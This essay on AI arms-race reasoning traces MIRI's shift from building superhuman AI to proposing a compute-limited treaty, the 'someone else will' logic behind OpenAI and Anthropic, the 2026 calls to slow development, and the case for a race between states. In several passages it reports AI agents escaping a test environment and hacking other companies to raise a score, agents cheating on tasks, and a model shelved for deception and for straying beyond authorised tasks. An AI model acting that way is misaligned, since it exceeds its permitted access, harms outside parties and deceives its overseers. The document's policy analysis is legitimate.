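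Timing also matters, because opportunities to avoid an arms race are brief. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the lessons scholars have drawn from nuclear history, describes the years just after 1945 as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding one. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes restrictions that would stop the training of larger models but let people keep using existing ones. Most users would lose nothing they already have, but investors in the new data centres would lose a great deal, since they are counting on better models to earn their money back.

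## From building first to calling for a halt

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI before anyone else did. The institute, which changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, now argues that nobody should build one, perhaps for decades. It has produced one of the most detailed plans for stopping the training of larger AI models.

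### How the position moved

In a series of autobiographical essays from 2008, Yudkowsky traced his early mistakes to a belief he had held as a teenager, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and act on it. If that were true, developers would have little to do except make the machine intelligent. By 2001 he doubted it enough to work on Friendly goals, and over the next year or two he concluded that an AI without the right goals would probably kill everyone. He also realised that he might have caused this himself if he had been able to fund his plans.

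This made him more careful, but for years he still wanted to build first. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) mentions Joy's call for global restrictions and answers that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive treaty "difficult to enforce". The Institute's main approach was therefore to promote Friendly AI. "Difficult" is milder than what Yudkowsky wrote in 2001, and the paper lists international cooperation among the subjects worth studying. But it also treats AI as mainly a software problem and warns of a possible glut of hardware by the time somebody writes the software. If that had been right, a treaty limiting chips would have come too late to do much good.

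MIRI spent most of the following decade on theory. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* sets out what researchers need to understand before anyone can safely build a superhuman AI, and many of the papers MIRI lists from 2015 and 2016 each study a small part of that problem. One, by Jessica Taylor, describes a "quantilizer", which chooses at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the actions a person might take, so it rarely does anything extreme. An ordinary optimiser takes whichever action scores highest, which may be something its designers never imagined. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

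Yudkowsky called for a halt in *Time* magazine in March 2023, in response to an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted a limit on the computing power anyone could use for training, which would fall as algorithms improved, and governments willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. In 2000, one of his rules for supporters had been not to meddle in politics. The *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* said that policy and communications would now probably be a higher priority than research.

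In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Nobody can give a trained model a particular goal by adjusting its billions of numbers by hand, or tell from those numbers how it would behave in a new situation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points to groups of AI agents that worked together in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and get internet access. Such incidents are good evidence that the leading companies cannot reliably control what their systems try to do, but weaker evidence that AI would cause extinction, which would take much more capable systems.

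MIRI still expects those systems soon. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Yudkowsky was about as pessimistic in 1999, when he feared nanotechnology and wanted to build an AI as quickly as possible. A short timeline can therefore support either hurrying or stopping, depending on one's other beliefs.

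### The premises of 2001 and 2025

| Premise | Yudkowsky in 2001 | MIRI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of making an AI safe | He had most of the theory, and using it would add at most a tenth to the work | Nobody knows how, and finding out may take decades |
| Who is likely to be first | Very able researchers, who would probably understand Friendliness | A company under pressure to move fast, which would fail like anyone else |
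| Value of delay | Negative, because nanotechnology might come first and AI would get easier to build | Very high, because researchers need the time |
| Coordination | Humanity is not united enough to decide such a thing | The United States and China could lead a halt if they understood the danger |
| Computing | Cheap chips will eventually put AI within anyone's reach | The most advanced AI needs thousands of scarce chips |

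The conclusion depended mostly on the first premise. Suppose humanity has a 30 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology without an AI's help, the most that Yudkowsky's old estimate allowed. If an early AI has a 50 per cent chance of being Friendly, waiting cannot improve the odds. If it has a 5 per cent chance, waiting is better as long as a later AI's chance is above 17 per cent. Yudkowsky could therefore have come to favour delay just by changing his mind about how hard Friendliness is, without fearing nanotechnology any less.

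Which team is first also stops mattering, because a well-meaning team that does not know how to make an AI safe is no better than a careless one.

MIRI's view of coordination has changed less than its call for a treaty suggests. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) agree that if only cautious developers stop, the others will carry on. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. So they accept "someone else will" as an argument against stopping alone, but not against an agreement that covers everyone. Accordingly,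 one of the key points in *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), an account of MIRI's position, is that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

### Limits on chips and training

In 2001 Yudkowsky expected the computing needed for AI to become affordable for factions and eventually for a lone hacker. Each calculation has become much cheaper since then, but developers have increased the number of calculations even faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic. The number used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, completing 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days would take about 12,000 chips costing some $370 million.

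The chips are also scarce. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and demand still exceeds supply. Besides the near-monopolies of TSMC and ASML, Scher and colleagues point out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and that two or three companies dominate the market for the fast memory those chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but for now a few factories make nearly all the important AI chips.

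The draft agreement makes use of this concentration. A council that initially consists of the United States and China would oversee a technical body, which would enforce these limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training a new model | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
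| Further training of a model that already exists | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s, about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

Scher and colleagues matched their limit on undeclared clusters to their limit on training. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an undeclared cluster would be too slow for a banned run. People could keep using today's models, but the ban would cover training on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Some 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set thresholds, and MIRI's is the strictest. Of the other three, one would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two would allow it up to 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues set their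 limit low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

Governments would first have to find the chips. Each country would have 120 days to declare its clusters. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because of its size and power use, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. For the smaller clusters, authorities would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

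Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could run models for users but not train them. Inspectors could also rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. Secure controls built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but these controls could take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would have to work on site at first.

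Because inspectors would mostly count chips and calculations, these checks largely avoid Yudkowsky's 2001 objection that a court could not tell whether programmers had followed a theory of safe AI.

### How long a fixed limit would hold

A fixed limit on computing becomes weaker over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) arrives at about the same rate from the falling cost of running open models. Other recent estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the rate is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year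 for models released between 2023 and 2025, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year.

Suppose that a dangerous model would take N FLOP to train with today's methods, the limit is L, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. Somebody could train the model within the limit after

years = log(N ÷ L) ÷ log(r)

The table applies this to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | If the dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | If it takes 10²⁸ FLOP today |
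|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed limit would not remain effective for the decades that MIRI wants. The rule about clusters has the same problem. At threefold a year, one H100 could do the work of sixteen after two and a half years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says an H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so an ordinary PC could do that work a year or two later. Chips are also getting cheaper. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, a cluster that costs $500,000 today will cost about $37,000 in five years, and many more people will be able to afford one, which would make Yudkowsky's lone hacker a problem again.

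MIRI's answer is to restrict research as well. The draft would ban or closely supervise work on more efficient training and better AI chips, and the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately for thirty days. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would also let an international agency lower its limit as algorithms improve. Lowering the limits helps only until they cover ordinary computers, so the restrictions on research matter more in the long run. They are also much harder to enforce, because developing an idea doesn't require a factory. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose interviewing them, tracking where they work and protecting whistleblowers. The Soviet biological weapons programme involved at least as many people and still stayed secret for years, though no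 inspectors were looking for it.

A cap on computing might itself slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured improvement to two changes, including the switch to the transformer design used in today's language models. Epoch AI explains that these changes help more as training runs get larger. In small experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from larger training runs and would stop under a cap. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the proposed limit. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

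The highest estimates probably exaggerate the danger too, because they measure how quickly developers catch up with capabilities that already exist. One way to catch up is to train a small model on the output of a larger one. During a halt, developers could keep copying today's best models this way, but they would have no stronger model to copy.

The draft has a more serious weakness in the AI use it allows. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to the creation of superhuman AI, so inspectors needed to look mainly for training. Now that AI models write most of the leading laboratories' code, a treaty would also have to monitor what people use permitted models for, to stop the models from doing banned research. Scher and colleagues warned that this would become harder, perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

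### Objections and MIRI's replies

Many critics say governments will never agree to a halt. MIRI replies in its *Summary* that political will is often missing until an alarming event or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. It proposes starting with smaller steps, in which the United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and then warn each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate limits on training while jointly testing inspection methods, and finally turn the results into an international agreement. MIRI has also collected Chinese statements in favour of international AI governance, though making such statements is much easier than admitting foreign inspectors. Political will sometimes appears quickly, but if it takes five years, the calculation above suggests that limits on chips could be far less useful by then.

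Supporters of a global halt disagree about whether anyone should stop first. The blogger Scott Alexander favours a global pause but opposes a campaign that mainly asks companies to stop alone. Mowshowitz (2026) criticises his position in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional unilateral pause, in which a company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes if nobody follows. This would limit the company's losses if the others carry on, and it would test the claim that they will.

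Other critics think a halt would do harm even if it worked. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants slower progress but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He says this is far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

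A long halt could delay AI that would save a very large number of lives. About 62 million people die each year, so some 1.2 billion would die during a twenty-year halt, equal to 15 per cent of the people now alive. If a successful AI would end death, as Yudkowsky hoped in 2001, then someone who cares only about people now alive should accept the halt only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 15 percentage points. MIRI puts the risk far above that. But Scher and colleagues also argue that a 10 per cent risk should be enough to persuade governments. That risk would justify a twenty-year halt only for those who give weight to future generations or doubt that AI would save so many lives.

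Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They answer that superhuman AI poses a greater risk of authoritarianism because it could give a handful of people control over everyone else. They suggest joint international control and narrow legal powers as safeguards. Some people would prefer a short pause during which AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on.

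The draft also allows cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort, on facilities developing superhuman AI. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack anyway, and that inspections and a procedure for settling disputes would make this less likely. That is plausible for a small project in a country that has refused to join. These measures would help little if the United States or China broke the agreement, because both have nuclear weapons and either can veto the council's decisions. The treaty would therefore last only as long as both governments feared superhuman AI more than falling behind.

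## Inevitability as a reason to found and run AI companies

The Singularity Institute never built its benevolent AI, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, who could raise far more money, later used the same reasoning. They believed that if they did not build powerful AI, someone else would. In 2026 the heads of both companies began asking governments and competitors to help them slow down.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

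On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anything could keep people from building AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, Altman thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top fifty or so researchers, pay them as a start-up would, and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

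This argument doesn't consider delay. A new laboratory would also compete with Google instead of replacing it, so Altman needed a reason to think two competitors would be better than one leader.

The most likely reason is that he and Musk feared one company would control the technology. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. In a 2016 message archived at Internal Tech Emails, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In another, from 2017, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever mentioned Musk's concern that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". A second strong laboratory is a sensible protection against a monopoly but a poor one against an accident, because in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams usually make everyone less careful.

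Altman thought governments had some power over AI, and in March 2015 he called for regulation of advanced AI on his blog. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* records that in June he told Musk a letter on regulation should wait until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Under this plan, they would already be running one of the companies subject to the rules when they asked for them.

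When OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, its founders argued that not needing to make money would let them put a good outcome for everyone ahead of their own interests. The 2018 OpenAI Charter added that campaigning for safety would not be enough, and that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence.

To discourage racing, OpenAI also promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years. The promise resembles the merging of teams that Armstrong and colleagues recommend. However, OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the promise works best if one project is clearly ahead. Shane Legg already thinks Minimal AGI is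 more likely than not before 2028, although Minimal AGI is a lower standard than the charter's and he was not predicting which company would succeed. OpenAI is still competing with Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

### Anthropic and the race to the top

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained why people who worry about AI should build it. It expected rapid progress, partly because the computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. It also argued that some dangers appear only in large models and some safety methods work only on them, so researchers need access to the most advanced systems. Because those systems are expensive, the company has a reason to sell products.

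Anthropic acknowledged that this could speed up the race. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed the rush by a few months at most, which is good evidence for the "someone else will" argument. But OpenAI's founders had used the same argument to justify starting their company.

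*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", which means showing that careful practices are compatible with commercial success so that competitors copy them. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means hurrying to build a safe AI before others build an unsafe one, which was roughly the Singularity Institute's plan.

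He also concedes the main difficulty. A leading company can pull others upwards with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

Amodei made a much stronger claim about inevitability in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. If one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the companies in democracies held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He thought the creation of powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He called what lay ahead a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026).

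He also described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities beneath the swings in public opinion. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, noted that he was reinterpreting the scaling laws as uneven in detail but smooth overall, much as people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it still holds. As with Kurzweil's chart, the increase happened when hardly anyone was trying to stop it.

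### When joining the race makes it safer

The argument for founding a careful company needs more than inevitability. Let r be the chance that the existing companies will cause a disaster. A new company has a chance q of building the decisive system first, and its system would cause a disaster with probability s. Competition from the newcomer, or its good example, changes the risk from the others to r′. Joining makes the world safer if

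qs + (1 − q)r′ < r

Suppose that r is 30 per cent and that the newcomer is much more careful, with an s of 10 per cent.

| Newcomer's chance of being first | Joining helps if the others' risk stays below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% |

A newcomer with an even chance of winning can reduce the total risk even if it makes its rivals far more reckless, but one with a 10 per cent chance can do so only if it makes them just slightly more reckless. This gives careful founders a reason to aim for the lead, but a serious attempt to take the lead also puts the most pressure on everyone else.

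The first row fits the Race to the Top. Anthropic does some good if its example makes its competitors safer, even if it never builds the decisive system. But if its presence makes them hurry, it does harm unless it has a fair chance of building that system itself. The formula also depends on the newcomer's estimate of its own safety, which it can easily exaggerate. If s is really 30 per cent too, joining helps only by making the others more careful.

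The calculation leaves out timing. If a new company brings powerful AI forward by two years, everyone loses two years of preparation, even if the companies take the same care.

### More rivals and more money

Since 2015, people who distrusted the existing laboratories have repeatedly founded new ones.

| Company | Founded | Link to earlier laboratories | What its founders wanted to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
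| OpenAI | 2015 | Musk had invested in DeepMind | Google controlling AI |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Its founders left OpenAI | AI development without enough attention to safety |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk had co-founded OpenAI | OpenAI and Google leading the field |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist | Commercial pressure on safety work |

In March 2023, Musk signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause and registered xAI. According to Hagy (2023), Musk and Altman agree that AI could wipe out humanity and are racing each other to build a safe superintelligence for that reason.

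These companies created only some of the competition. Meta and several Chinese firms entered for ordinary commercial reasons, and some of the researchers who joined OpenAI or Anthropic would otherwise have made Google stronger. Still, OpenAI's founders used the fear of a rival to justify adding one laboratory in 2015, and each new laboratory then became another rival for others to fear.

There is also evidence that the newcomers shortened the timeline. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it did not release to the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google released its own chatbot within months and merged its two main AI laboratories. Google was in no hurry until OpenAI gave it a reason, so at least the pace depended on who was competing. Someone who believes in inevitability can still fairly say that the technology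 already existed at Google.

Staying at the frontier also cost much more than OpenAI's founders had planned for. They started with pledges of $1 billion and expected to spend only a small part of it in the first few years. By October 2020 Altman was writing that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without "many billions of dollars". In its account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI says it later realised it would have to change its structure to attract enough capital. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

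Investors who put in large sums expect growth. Altman insists that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He may mean it, but a company that depends on outside money has less freedom to stop than the nonprofit he described in 2015.

### What a place at the frontier has achieved

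Anthropic's best argument for working at the frontier is that researchers learn things from powerful models that they could not learn from weak ones. The September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. It compares studying the alignment risks of 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

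Amodei uses that comparison to explain why a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The comparison also weakens part of the case Anthropic made that year, since the frontier models Anthropic wanted to study were the ones he now compares to bacteria. He could reply that nobody can study today's models without first building a company able to make them. But safety researchers need access to a model more than they need to own it. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic, and if governments had required such access earlier, there would have been less need for a safety-minded competitor.

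The record on norms is moderately favourable. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied more capable models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Later that month, companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House that, according to Amodei, encouraged similar steps across the industry.

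It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic caused. The British government had asked companies for safety policies before its 2023 AI summit, and a serious security incident had alarmed the whole industry by September 2026.

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the Race to the Top has real effects but doubts that it is worthwhile. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, so it encourages others to join both races. He thinks even the best company's precautions are inadequate, and if so, the harm from the second race outweighs the benefit of the first. He adds that Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place.

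Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. OpenAI defends competition more directly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Altman's original worry about Google is still part of OpenAI's case, even though there are now several strong competitors.

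### The companies ask to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to get a better score on a test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. He said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare.

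A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. Amodei, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, all signed it. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) explains that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

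This request treats the "someone else will" argument as a problem people can work on, since better ways of checking on rivals would make it safer to slow down. OpenAI endorsed the effort. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes the company's statement that the world may at some point need to pace the rate of AI progress.

At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared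 that a similar group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the call, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, called the essay "a real reversal", and it was one on the question of slowing down. In January Amodei had thought a substantial slowdown untenable because others would carry on. Both of his reasons for changing his mind are evidence of danger rather than of what others would do. This fits the two-player game described earlier, in which a higher chance of disaster stabilises mutual restraint that would otherwise collapse. It also suggests that "untenable" was partly a judgement about how worried people were, and their level of worry changed within eight months.

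### The shelved model and the speed limit

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls the decision one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour.

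The decision shows that a company in a fierce race can withhold a finished product. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the episode is evidence that the company could delay for weeks and only weak evidence about whether it could stop for years.

Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it.

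Even so, the delay is small compared with Anthropic's speedup. Earlier that month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that a group had found Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. At that pace, a year with six weeks of inactivity and 46 weeks of work would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

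Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help develop the next one. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors.

The length of the waiting period matters most if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Suppose each model does most of the work of building its successor, and that this work eventually takes almost no time. The waiting period then limits how many generations of models can be built in a year.

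| Waiting period | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

A 90-day wait would therefore turn Good's intelligence explosion into a series of steps, with time to test each model before it builds another. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, with two weeks to evaluate each. Either rule would slow progress much less today, when a new generation takes months and people still do much of the work, because staff could keep using older models during the wait.

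### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company bends regulation to its own advantage. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that the companies want rules to protect their market position and block newcomers. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had already dismissed the alarm about AI in September, when he suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

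The suspicion is reasonable, because audits cost a rich company relatively little and a slowdown that preserves the current order helps whoever is ahead. But some of what Amodei proposes would hurt Anthropic. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they comply with regulation. A company that only wanted to keep out competitors would probably ask for the opposite of both.

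Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, criticises Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation changes what is profitable. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. His objection is a reason to take decisions about the pace of AI development away from the companies, which Amodei's proposed law would partly do.

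OpenAI's proposals leave more to the companies. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would raise them only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Altman and Brockman specify no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Such limits would last only while every leading company chose to respect them.

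### What Amodei now thinks possible

Amodei now believes that companies in democratic countries can slow down together, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. He thinks Congress could require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants the government to be able to block a release, or even an internal training run, if a model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He prefers such thresholds to a cap on computing power because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be checked. He thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

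He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as a whole. In September he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In practice, his own rule could differ less from a pause than this suggests. If a model reached the threshold and nobody knew how to make it safe, its developer could not go further until somebody did, which might take years.

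Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a general pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are very large, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Only the first reason depends on what rivals would do, and the rival that worries him most is China. The other two would count against a pause even if every competitor agreed to it and kept its word.

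## Inevitability in the argument for a race between states

Many people in Washington share Amodei's fear that an authoritarian state will build powerful AI first, and the state they have in mind is usually China. In their version of the argument, superintelligence is coming on a trend that anyone can plot, so the only open question is which country gets it first.

### From straight lines to a government project

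Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the clearest case for a race between states in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, forecasts progress by adding up growth in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for better algorithms.

| Source of growth | Past trend per year | Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2023 to 2027 |
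|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | About 3-fold | 100-fold to 1,000-fold |
| More efficient algorithms | About 3-fold | 10-fold to 1,000-fold |
| Both together | About 10-fold | 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold, with a best guess of 100,000-fold |

Aschenbrenner compared OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a clever high-school student. He expected an equally large jump by the end of 2027, to models that could do the work of an AI researcher. He wrote that accepting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

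He knew that the trends depended on people's decisions. He estimated that the computing used for training was growing almost five times as fast as Moore's law because companies were spending so much more. Four years at the past trend would give a factor of 10,000, and his best guess was higher because it assumed that spending would speed up further. He also warned that the error bars were large and that developers might run out of text to train on. The forecast has held up well so far, since AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

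The graph has no data on countries, so Aschenbrenner bases his case for a race between states on a claim about war, which he makes in *The free world must prevail*. In 1991 an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of a year or two, perhaps even months, would be equally decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, while China has several hundred. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find and disable even submarines and mobile launchers, which is possible but doesn't follow from a trend in computing.

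He also thought China could catch up. Huawei's AI chip cost only two to three times as much as an NVIDIA chip for the same performance, and in ten years China had built about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Above all, security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms or a finished model.

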